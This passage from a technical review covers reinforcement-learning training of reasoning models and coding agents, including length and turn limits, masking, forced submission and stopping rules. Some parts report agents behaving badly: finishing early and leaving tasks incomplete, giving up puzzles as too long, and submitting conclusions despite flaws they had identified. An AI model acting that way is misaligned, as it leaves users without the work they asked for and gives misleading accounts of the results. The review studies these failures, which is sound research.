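Other teams found that masking does help, at least in some settings. In the DAPO experiments, adding it to ordinary GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. A change that let unlikely tokens gain probability faster raised the score to 38%, and the gradual length penalty raised it to 41%. Two further changes, unrelated to the limit, raised it to 50%. The researchers added these techniques one after another, so the 3-point gain from the gradual penalty doesn't show how much it would help alone.

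The most systematic comparison is by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, and ran each stage with and without masking. At 8K, where about 30% of responses ran over at first, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it was harmful, as these scores show:

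| Test | Masked, 32K limit in testing | Penalised, 32K | Masked, 64K | Penalised, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The maths differences are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. The programming gaps are larger, and all eight comparisons favour the penalty.

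Pardo and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of time limit explains much of this pattern. If a model trains with 8K tokens but will have 32K in use, the limit exists only for training, and scoring a cut-off response as wrong penalises reasoning that would have had time to finish. If the limit is 32K in both training and use, it is part of the task, and a response that overruns it has failed. The distinction doesn't explain why the penalised model was still ahead when the test limit rose to 64K, or why He and colleagues found no benefit from masking at 8K. The two teams started from different models and used different questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

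The benefit of masking also depends on what the cut-off responses contain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested masking on two 8-billion-parameter models and found that it helped substantially with a limit of 8K tokens but little with 20K. Many of the responses cut off at 8K contained normal reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. More of those cut off at 20K were repetitive and might never have ended, so there was less good reasoning for masking to protect.

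Liu, Liu and colleagues also found a benefit that the split into two factors doesn't predict. Without masking, endless repetition made up a growing share of the overlong responses, while with masking this share fell and stayed low. They suggest that penalising truncated text makes the model worse at stopping when it should. One possible reason is that a truncated response contains no end token, so the penalty falls on the reasoning before the cut and doesn't directly train the model when to stop.

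If some cut-off responses deserve a penalty and others don't, a developer can try to separate them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, train programming models and mask a response only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has reached the maximum length.
- It is correct or incomplete, not definitely wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple check for repetition.
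- A random draw selects it, with a probability the developer sets.

With every cut-off response masked, accuracy rose quickly, then declined. Masking fewer slowed the early gains but led to a higher peak, and masking 30% lengthened responses about as fast as masking all. With limits of 4K tokens in training and 8K in testing, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% on LiveCodeBench with the full method, compared with 36.3% with either GRPO or a version of DAPO. The full method also changes how randomly the model picks its tokens during training, so the mask may not account for all of the gain.

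Masking can also remove too much data. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run where most responses were legitimately long and routinely hit the limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch, and the few responses left in each group tended to have the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Verma gives no figures, but the example of two correct responses and six cut-off ones shows how this can happen. The loss did not reveal the cause, and the remedy was to raise the limit so that good responses could finish. Verma advises tracking what share of the batch a mask removes, which is sensible in any setting, including the multi-turn episodes of coding agents.

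Training with a high limit from the start takes more computing time, so many developers begin with a low one. The evidence on whether this does lasting harm is mixed. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that an 8K stage lowered their model's AIME 2025 score at first but helped later. After training at 16K, the model reached 56.7% with the 8K stage and 51.8% without it. They think the short limit taught the model to reason more concisely. Li, Huang and colleagues found that strict early limits made their programming models' responses shorter and less varied, and that models trained long enough under those limits barely recovered when the limit rose.

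### Using the limit to shorten responses

Some developers use the length limit to get shorter responses. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over the limit and lowers the limit with each round of training. Another method, LCPO, states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. Stating the target in the prompt is similar to Pardo and colleagues' time-awareness.

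*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stops responses before the length limit if they seem to be failing. At each token, it compares the probability of the chosen token with that of the model's top choice, and keeps a running average of the gap. If this average gets too high relative to the estimated value of the current state, *ESPO* ends the response, assigns a fixed failure reward and moves to an absorbing state, with no bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues recommend the opposite for truncation, and *ESPO*'s approach makes sense only if the response would probably have failed anyway.

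In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 73.2% on three sets of maths problems, compared with 71.2% for ordinary PPO, and used 22% fewer tokens in training. On AIME 2024, the full method scored 46.3%, ordinary PPO scored 45.3%, and a version that stopped responses at random at the same rate scored 42.4%, so the improvement depended on choosing which responses to stop. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sometimes stops a response that would have recovered.

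### Biases that need no limit

Training can change the length of responses even if none reaches a limit. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace one such bias to the way GRPO averages the loss (the quantity that training minimises). GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens before combining the responses. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.25, each token carries a weight of −0.00025 when the response is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000025 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response much less than each token of a short one. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones.

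The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer responses as training progressed, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of the growth may have come from this bias. They found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, some of which predate GRPO. Their own version, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. With these changes, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and accuracy did not fall. Later work also supports the explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both wrong and correct responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with this kind of averaging wrote longer responses when it was wrong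 than when it was right.

DAPO and the Skywork team average over all the tokens in a group or batch instead. This gives more weight to responses cut off at a length limit, because they are always among the longest in their group. Suppose a cut-off response has 8,000 tokens, a wrong one has 2,000, and both have an advantage of −0.25. Averaging over each response first gives the two equal weight in the update, while averaging over all tokens gives the cut-off response four times the weight, so scoring it as wrong discourages overrunning more strongly. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens helped models with no previous instruction training, but instruction-trained models usually did better with the original method.

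Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that negative rewards themselves lengthen responses. Their main analysis concerns PPO, which in its usual setup gives most of the credit or blame for the final reward to the last few tokens. A parameter λ controls how quickly this fades towards the start of the response. If R is the final reward minus the value estimate just before it, and T is the number of tokens, the average loss is roughly

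−R/(T(1 − λ))

At λ = 0.95, the loss is −20R/T. With R = −0.5, it is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so training favors the longer of two failed responses. With a positive R, the shorter response has the lower loss.

This resembles the case of the robot that gains by falling later when its only reward is a discounted penalty for falling. The delay improved the robot's return, whereas the return here is −0.5 at any length and the preference comes from how the algorithm calculates its loss.

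Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a small model on four maths problems that it never solved, with a reward of −0.5 every time and a limit of 20,000 tokens. The responses grew longer as the loss fell. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it. The formula divides by length, so the loss would fall as responses grew, whatever made them grow. They also show that wrong answers tend to be longer. On 500 maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 3,200 tokens when right and 10,400 when wrong. Hard questions could explain some of that gap, since they are likely to produce both longer working and more mistakes.

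They disagree with Liu, Chen and colleagues about why GRPO affects response length. They point out that as a response gets longer, the sum of its token losses grows along with the divisor, so the division alone doesn't explain the effect. They attribute it instead to the end token. Training makes this token less likely when a finished response has a negative advantage, which encourages the model to keep writing at that point, and more likely when the advantage is positive. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that wrong answers lengthen responses and correct ones shorten them. The end-token effect would remain after removing the division, but Dr. GRPO's success suggests that the division caused much of the growth.

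The end-token effect may also help explain why masking led to more overrunning in the Skywork experiments. In the group of eight, the penalty on each of the four wrong responses makes the model less likely to stop where that response ended. Masking increases this penalty from −0.25 to −0.33 and removes the penalty on the two responses that didn't stop.

Training can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened a model's responses almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward with brief answers and no reasoning. The paper's own method also rewarded substantive reasoning steps. Without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. Adding the penalty kept their length steady.

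## Turn limits and submission in training coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that repairs or extends a software project by issuing commands over many turns. Developers limit the length of its episodes, as they do with reasoning models. But an agent that runs out of turns leaves behind edited files that may already fix the bug, so developers have to decide whether to count a fix the agent never submitted.

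### From bug report to submission

At the start of an episode, the agent receives a bug report or feature request and a working copy of the project. On each turn, it writes some reasoning and a tool call, which is a command to search the code, edit files or run programs, and then reads the output. Most episodes take dozens of turns. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected practice episodes from two stronger models, and most of the successful ones took 20 to 60 turns.

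The agent ends the episode by submitting a patch, which is the set of changes it made. A program then runs the tests the patch should make pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the agent writes its patch to a file with one tool and submits it with a separate command, so it can save a finished repair without ever submitting it.

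A submission terminates an episode, but the episode is truncated if the agent first reaches a limit on turns, time or the number of tokens in its context, which holds everything it has read and written. In training, SWE-Master limits each episode to 150 turns, 108K tokens and 5,400 seconds. Over 150 turns, that averages about 720 tokens, including command output, and 36 seconds per turn, so a few long files or slow test runs can end an episode well before turn 150.

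Three teams encountered this problem between July 2025 and February 2026 and chose different solutions. All three train with variants of GRPO, so they have no value estimate to use in place of the missing part of a truncated episode.

### Ignoring every episode that reaches a limit

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that the company and Agentica trained from Qwen3-32B, using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 23% to 42.2%.

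The team masked any episode that reached the context limit, the turn limit or a 20-minute timeout, so the agent received no reward for a correct patch it never submitted. This method, which they call compact filtering, extends DAPO's overlong filtering from token limits to limits on turns and time.

Together AI gives two reasons for rewarding only deliberate submissions. An agent may write a correct patch without realising it, for example by fixing the bug in the first ten steps and then changing unrelated files. If the tests still pass, a reward would reinforce the pointless edits along with the fix, and training can collapse as such habits accumulate. Requiring a deliberate submission should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident. The company also credits the filter with spreading the agent's reasoning over more steps. During training, the average number of steps rose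 while the average response length fell, so the agent wrote much less at each step.

Together AI supports the first reason with a comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, where filtering prevented or delayed the collapse. It reports the result only as a chart and doesn't say what reward cut-off episodes earned without the filter. Its explanation implies that they earned the full reward if the patch passed. If so, the comparison shows that filtering is better than fully rewarding unsubmitted patches that pass, but not that it is better than scoring them as failures. The evidence on steps and response length is even weaker because it comes from a single run with the filter on, and the agent might have changed in the same way without it.

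### Charging for each turn

A month later, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) warned against masking long episodes in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. In their experience, an agent often exceeds the context limit because it is stuck repeating the same actions. Masking these episodes removes the examples that would teach it to avoid such loops, so loops may become more frequent during training. They also pointed out that the algorithm depends on its data being a fair sample of the agent's behaviour, which is no longer true after the longest episodes are removed.

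Golubev and colleagues did not test this by training an agent with masking, and the evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Masking raised the share of cut-off responses in the Skywork experiments, but in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* it reduced endless repetition.

The Nebius team adapted DAPO's gradual length penalty to count turns instead of tokens. For an episode of n turns with a maximum of N, they add the following to the test reward:

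- 0, if n is less than 10
- −(n − 10)/(N − 10), if n is 10 or more

The maximum was 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. Each turn after the tenth therefore lowers the reward by 1/30 of a point in the first stage and 1/70 in the second. Such a turn is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3.3 percentage points in the first stage or 1.4 in the second. A correct patch submitted after 25 turns earns 0.5 in the first stage and about 0.79 in the second. A correct patch submitted on the last permitted turn earns 0, the same as a wrong one submitted within nine turns.

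This is a step cost, and it can reward giving up. Suppose all ten attempts at a task fail in the first stage, nine after 40 turns and one after 8. The average reward is −0.9, so the attempt that quit early is 0.9 above average and the others are 0.1 below. The agent therefore learns to fail sooner on tasks it can't yet solve. For the second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks the agent had never solved, which should have limited this effect.

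The agent got better at solving tasks and did not learn to give up in general. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful episodes raised this to 20.5%, the first stage of reinforcement learning to 35.7% and the second to 39.0%. During the second stage, the agent took more turns on average and ended more of its episodes by submitting. The smaller penalty for each turn may have contributed, but the team also doubled the context limit and chose harder tasks, so the cause is unclear.

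### Testing the patch anyway

Song and colleagues started from a model already trained on long episodes from stronger models. Early in reinforcement learning, it sometimes wrote tests, revised them and reran them without ever submitting. About 20% of episodes ran out of turns or tokens and scored zero. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

Song and colleagues tested the patches from these episodes and found that 24.3% solved the task. In about 5% of all episodes, then, the agent had fixed the bug but scored zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to underconfidence, which led the agent to check its work repeatedly, and to the agent's own tests, which were stricter than the task required.

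Their remedy is forced submission. When an episode reaches a limit, the program submits whatever patch exists at that point and runs the tests. The reward is

- 1, if the agent submitted a correct patch
- 0.5, if the program had to submit it and it was correct
- 0, if the patch was wrong

They still mask some episodes, but only when the container or server fails, which has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

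After every turn, the environment also reports the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining. This is the same remedy as Pardo and colleagues' time-awareness, but it covers only the step limit, one of three. An agent with 60 steps left may be about to run out of tokens or time without warning. Song and colleagues don't test the counter separately from the other changes.

They compared forced submission with DeepSWE's masking, starting from the same fine-tuned model. With masking, the reward fell continuously until training collapsed. With forced submission at half reward, the reward rose steadily and episodes became longer. The results appear only as curves, but the difference between the two runs is large.

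However, the comparison changes two things at once. Forced submission rewards correct patches that the agent didn't submit and penalizes wrong ones, whereas masking does neither. Song and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to scoring cut-off episodes at zero and don't mention masking. If that collapse happened in a separate run without masking, then training collapsed both with and without the mask, and the missing reward for correct patches is a likelier cause than the missing penalty for wrong ones.

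### What each scheme pays

The table shows the reward for each outcome, with the ordinary 0-or-1 reward for comparison. For Nebius, "cut off" means the agent reached the turn limit. Golubev and colleagues don't say whether they test patches that the agent never submitted, so a correct but unsubmitted patch has two possible rewards.

| Scheme | Submitted and right | Submitted and wrong | Cut off and right | Cut off and wrong |
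|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only for submitted patches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSWE | 1 | 0 | Masked | Masked |
| Nebius | 0 to 1, less for more turns | −1 to 0, less for more turns | 0 if tested, −1 if not | −1 |
| SWE-Master | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Half reward might seem to encourage an agent to let its budget run out. Let p be the chance that its patch is right if it submits now, and q the chance if it keeps working until the program submits for it. Submitting now has an expected reward of p, and running out the budget has an expected reward of q/2. Running out is therefore better only if

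q > 2p

An agent with a 30% chance of being right would have to raise that chance above 60% to gain by running out of turns. An agent with a chance of 50% or more can't gain this way, because its chance can't rise above 100%.

An agent does better still by working until the last turn and then submitting, because it earns q instead of q/2. The step counter lets it time this. The scheme doesn't penalize extra turns, so an agent has no reason to submit early unless more work might damage the patch. This fits the trained model's behaviour in testing, where its episodes most often lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 turns.

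Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, the effect of half reward also depends on how hard the task is. SWE-Master makes four attempts at each task and subtracts the average reward of the other three from each attempt's reward. Suppose one attempt is cut off with a correct patch. If one of the other three submitted a correct patch and two submitted wrong ones, the cut-off attempt's advantage is 0.5 − 0.33 = +0.17, so training reinforces the whole episode, including the failure to submit. If all three submitted correct patches, the cut-off attempt's advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The agent learns to avoid running out of budget on easy tasks but not necessarily on hard ones.

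When an agent doubts its patch, however, masking discourages it from submitting the patch but not from running out of turns, because training penalises wrong submissions and not cut-off episodes, as in the earlier group of eight responses.

None of the three schemes rewards an agent for admitting that it can't solve a task. Golubev and colleagues note that a reward based only on success encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. They suggest training agents to state their confidence, so that the agents can decline when a solution is doubtful.

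### How far the three reports can be compared

Masking prevented or delayed a collapse in one report and led to a collapse in another, but the teams differed in almost everything else, as the table shows. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, before and after reinforcement learning.

| | DeepSWE | Nebius | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
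| Earlier fine-tuning | None | Its own successful episodes | Episodes from two stronger models |
| Training tasks | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench | A mixture of sets |
| Time or turn limit | 20 minutes | 40 turns, then 80 | 90 minutes and 150 turns |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Score | 23% to 42.2% | 20.5% to 39.0% | 57.8% to 61.4% |

The scores can't be used to rank the schemes. SWE-Master has the highest final score and the smallest gain, largely because fine-tuning had already raised its model from about 6% to 57.8%. Only Song and colleagues' test of masking compares two of the schemes on the same model and tasks, and it shows only that masking was worse for that model.

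The SWE-Master paper attributes the disagreement with DeepSWE to the starting point and the data. DeepSWE began without fine-tuning on agent episodes and trained on simpler tasks, while SWE-Master had already learned to work through long episodes. SWE-Master's success rate also kept improving until about 125 turns, whereas DeepSWE's rose by at most 2 points when Together AI raised its context limit in testing from 32K to 128K tokens. Ignoring long episodes in training does little harm to an agent that barely benefits from them.

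The two teams also describe opposite faults. Together AI worried about an agent that finds a correct patch without checking it, so a rule that favours careful submission would help. SWE-Master's model already checked too much, and the same rule would make it even less likely to submit. This explanation fits both results, but testing it would require training both models under both schemes.

### When training limits are shorter than test limits

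Pardo and colleagues' distinction between time limits that are part of the task and those used only to aid training applies here too. SWE-Master gives the agent 150 turns in both training and testing, so the limit is part of the task, and the agent should learn to submit within it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* gives the agent 60 turns and 64K tokens in training but 150 turns and 128K tokens in testing. The shorter limit exists only to reduce the cost of training, which strengthens the case against scoring a cut-off episode as a failure.

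A limit that is too low for the task can also stop an agent from learning. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web, and compared context limits of 64K and 128K tokens. The model gave a valid answer 99.88% of the time at 128K, but only 66.97% at 64K. The 64K limit kept cutting off episodes, and then the agent's responses and tool use declined sharply. The reward and the variety in the agent's choices both fell almost to zero. The researchers think too few episodes reached an answer to provide a useful signal. SWE-Master's early collapse looks similar, although that agent often had a correct patch and failed to submit it.

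Some developers both set high limits and use masking. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a documentation page on how the company trained its model Nemotron 3 Super, lists limits of 200 turns, 3,600 seconds and 196,608 tokens for full coding episodes, with 32 attempts at each task and a binary test reward. Both software stages use overlong filtering. NVIDIA doesn't publish a comparison with the filter off or the share of episodes the filter removes. Over 200 turns, the time limit allows an average of 18 seconds a turn, half of what SWE-Master allows, so many episodes could run out of time before they run out of turns.

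A turn limit can also change how an agent works within it. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate desktop and web applications using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. During training, the agents went from about one action per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, and episodes became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance. The agents combined predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, but still waited to see the result when it was uncertain. Wang and colleagues hadn't rewarded this directly. They think it happened because attempts that finished within the turn limit scored better than those that ran out of turns. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the turn limit to test it.

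### Learning from unfinished episodes

Long episodes can also exceed the training program's context limit. Wang and colleagues calculate that a 100-turn episode with screenshots can reach about 200K tokens, while their program can handle 144K. They create several training samples from each episode rather than dropping the end, which they argue would discard the turns where success or failure is decided and bias training towards the early part of the task. In later samples, short placeholders replace the older screenshots to leave room for recent ones. Every sample receives the reward for the whole episode.

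Results from coding agents suggest that late turns may matter less than this argument implies. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, with separate tasks for training and testing. In one version, the agent finished every episode and received the usual test reward, but learned only from its first 40 turns. It solved 49.8% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% when it learned from the whole episode. Yao and colleagues point out that the agent's choices are less certain early on, so training has more to change there. However, their episodes averaged about 60 turns, and the result may not hold for much longer ones or for screen-based tasks.

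They then stopped every episode after at most 40 turns. Another language model, the judge, scored the unfinished work against a checklist for that task. The checklist might include reproducing the bug, finding the relevant code or testing the changes. A stronger model had written the checklists in advance by comparing earlier attempts whose test results were known. No tests ran during training itself.

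The judge's score supplies what GRPO lacks at a truncation, an estimate of how the episode would have ended. It doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If V is an attempt's true chance of success and the judge's score is V + b, with the same error b for every attempt at that task, then the advantage is

(V + b) − (average V + b) = V − average V

The error cancels, so the judge only needs to get the differences between attempts right.

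The judge's scores were only loosely related to the test results. Over 21,938 pairs of attempts, it agreed with the tests about which was better 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, agents trained this way solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for ordinary training on full episodes, and used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. Part of the advantage may come from the 34.3% of groups in which every attempt got the same test result. These groups provide no signal under the ordinary reward. The judge could still distinguish most such attempts, and the method set aside only 9.9% of groups.

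The gain of 1.9 points is small, and the reported uncertainty covers only the testing, not the variation between training runs. The token savings don't count the tokens used in the earlier full episodes from which the checklists were made. If an episode stops at turn 40, the agent learns nothing from it about when to submit.

Another option is to restart an unproductive episode, as Nong and colleagues do with search agents. When an agent has written a great deal without reaching an answer, the program discards all its reasoning, searches and results and restarts it from the question, up to a fixed number of times. This frees the agent from a mistaken line of search. But if the training update also leaves out the discarded attempts, the Nebius warning applies, because the agent never learns to avoid the behaviour that led to the reset.

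For coding tasks, *SPROUT* (2026) lets an agent return to an intermediate point in an attempt instead of starting over. It records the state of the project and the agent's context between turns, so a new attempt can resume from any of those points. A verifier helps choose where to resume and how to continue. An agent that found the right file in 20 turns and then spent 60 on a bad repair could return to turn 20 and try a different repair.

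## Agents that decide for themselves when to stop

After training, an agent no longer collects rewards, but it still has to decide when its work is done. It may submit too early, or keep going until its budget runs out and submit nothing. Some agents also change how they work when they see signs that the budget is running low, as the Hopper with a clock did when it dived just before its time limit. Unlike the Hopper, which had an accurate clock, a language model may misjudge how much of its budget is left.

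### Wrapping up with room to spare

The term "context anxiety" comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and rebuilt it around Anthropic's language model. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window (the most tokens it can hold at once), it summarised its progress and moved quickly to finish. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it still had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but stated its estimates very precisely.

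Cognition's engineers first told the model at the start of the prompt not to finish early. That wasn't enough, so they repeated the instruction at the end. They also found, unexpectedly, that it worked well to switch on a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but cap its use at 200,000. The model then appeared to have most of its window left, and it behaved normally. This is good evidence that the model was responding to its apparent budget, because the engineers raised the apparent limit without letting it use the extra space. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model stopped early before or after the change.

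Anthropic had the same problem in its own software for long coding tasks. Its engineers tried compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so they used context resets, which start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a written handover. Resets solved the problem but added delay, complexity and token costs.

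A later model, Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior", and the engineers dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further, reporting that the behaviour was gone when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same software. Neither account includes measurements.

### Giving up on a long puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a related behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Six models attempted 270 puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves. A panel of language models checked each response for statements that the task was too long for the available tokens. The table shows the share of each model's failures in which it gave up for this reason.

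| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 gave up this way far less often than Sonnet 3.7, even though Cognition considered Sonnet 4.5 the first model it had seen that was aware of its context window. So a model may be able to abandon a task as too long without tracking its tokens. The puzzle also tests a different behavior from the one Cognition saw, because a model can refuse a puzzle before making a move, whereas Devin cut short work already under way.

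There was some reason to refuse the longest puzzles. If each move takes ten tokens to write, 4,095 moves take about 41,000 tokens. That fits within the typical limits of 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, but at the lower end it leaves little room to work out the solution.

Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. After each response, they asked the model how many tokens it had used. Models overestimated by 24% when their responses showed context anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they didn't. Among responses from the same model at the same number of disks, those showing context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less accurate and, when correct, 54% longer. These are correlations, and the models gave their estimates only after finishing, so the overestimates may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it.

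### Research agents that stop after four turns

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks based on published papers. For each task, the agent had to plan a study, run it and write a report without human help, which took 92 steps on average. Another AI agent then read the logs, code and reports and labelled the failures. It found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1%) and less definite signs of it in another 108.

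In one example, an agent using the model Qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and described what would disprove it, but had not run any experiments. It announced that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction, although nobody was there to give one.

In another run, the same model started some forecasting programs in the background, promised to check the results and asked what to focus on next. The software treated that message as the end of the run and shut the programs down. Fei and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the environment, so the count of 129 may leave out some runs that ended too soon. In both cases the agent behaved as if it were in a chat, where ending a turn hands the conversation back to a person.

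All the agents had fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues did not compare early stops with the remaining budget, so they can't rule out that pressure from the limits caused some of the stops. That pressure is unlikely to explain a run that lasted 65 seconds.

Other agents stopped too late. One had a usable result from its first simulation but decided that the measure it had used was flawed. It built a second version with a new measure, but this version was too slow. The run ended while the agent was still simplifying it, so the agent submitted nothing.

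A much more common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, was for the agent to identify a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then submit its conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent wrote that its main finding was "uninterpretable" because the model it had used for comparison was almost certainly broken, but still put the finding at the start of its abstract. Retraining that model would have taken a one-line change.

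### Requiring evidence before an agent can stop

A developer can also take the final decision away from the agent. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a system in which an agent can finish only by submitting a certificate that links each part of its answer to evidence. Suppose an agent has to report the combined sales of two regions. Its certificate would give the total, cite the two database results and name the operation that combines them. An ordinary program then checks that

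- the certificate belongs to this task and matches the log of tool calls
- every required answer is present
- each cited result exists, came from a successful call and covers the right region and dates
- the task allows the named operation, and repeating it gives the stated answer

If any check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent has to continue. An agent that has looked up only one region can't finish by guessing the other.

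Liu compared this with three other stopping rules. One was an existing critic that approved finished work under lenient rules, another added a single recovery attempt when the agent was stuck, and the last used a language model that read the whole log. Liu tested all four rules on 24 database tasks, with two starting points for each task. In one, the agent already had all the evidence, and in the other, something was missing or wrong. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 576 episodes. The main results leave out two tasks designed to test a known blind spot.

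| Stopping rule | Unsupported stops, incomplete start (of 66) | Supported answers, both starts (of 132) | Failed to stop, complete start (of 66) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with recovery | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the log | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Certificate | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The certificate prevented every unsupported stop, but it produced few additional answers. When the agent started with complete evidence, it always stopped, giving 66 supported answers with the certificate and 66 with the critic with recovery. When it started with incomplete evidence, it reached 31 supported answers with the certificate and 26 with the critic. In the other 35 certificate episodes that started with incomplete evidence, the certificate stopped the agent from giving an unsupported answer, but the agent didn't reach a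 supported one within its limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

On average, an episode with the certificate took 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than one with the critic with recovery, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The language model reading the log took even more turns and often did not stop when the work was complete.

Somebody has to specify in advance which answers a task requires and which calculations it allows. This is practical for database questions but would be much harder for open-ended research. A wrong answer can still pass if the specification leaves out a requirement or the log contains false data. Liu planted the faults deliberately, so 40 in 66 is not an estimate of how often agents stop too early in ordinary use.

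### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Stopping early is useful when a run would fail anyway. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, built a separate monitor that watches a coding agent and ends runs it predicts will fail. They trained only the monitor and gave the agent no reward for stopping, so the agent can't learn to avoid hard tasks by quitting.

The monitor is a set of five small language models, which the researchers fine-tuned on records of 4,867 programming tasks. They labelled each excerpt by whether the finished run passed its tests. A long run that eventually passed counted as a success, so the monitor learned to predict failure rather than just penalise length. At step 5 and every three steps after that, it reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the probability that the run will fail.

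The run stops if this estimate reaches a threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs held out from training. They found the highest estimate in each run and chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of these runs.

Stopping early saves money per solved task only if

g > m + r

where g is the share of the agents' running costs that it avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of successful runs that it stops by mistake. In one test, 425 complete runs cost $28.44 and the monitor cost $0.44, so m was about 1.5%. It stopped about 1% of successful runs, so it had to avoid more than 2.5% of running costs to be worthwhile. The reported saving implies that it avoided about 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, cost $33.20 as a monitor on the same runs, more than the runs themselves.

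The table shows the results for two sets of programming tasks and two models running the agent.

| Tasks and agent's model | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
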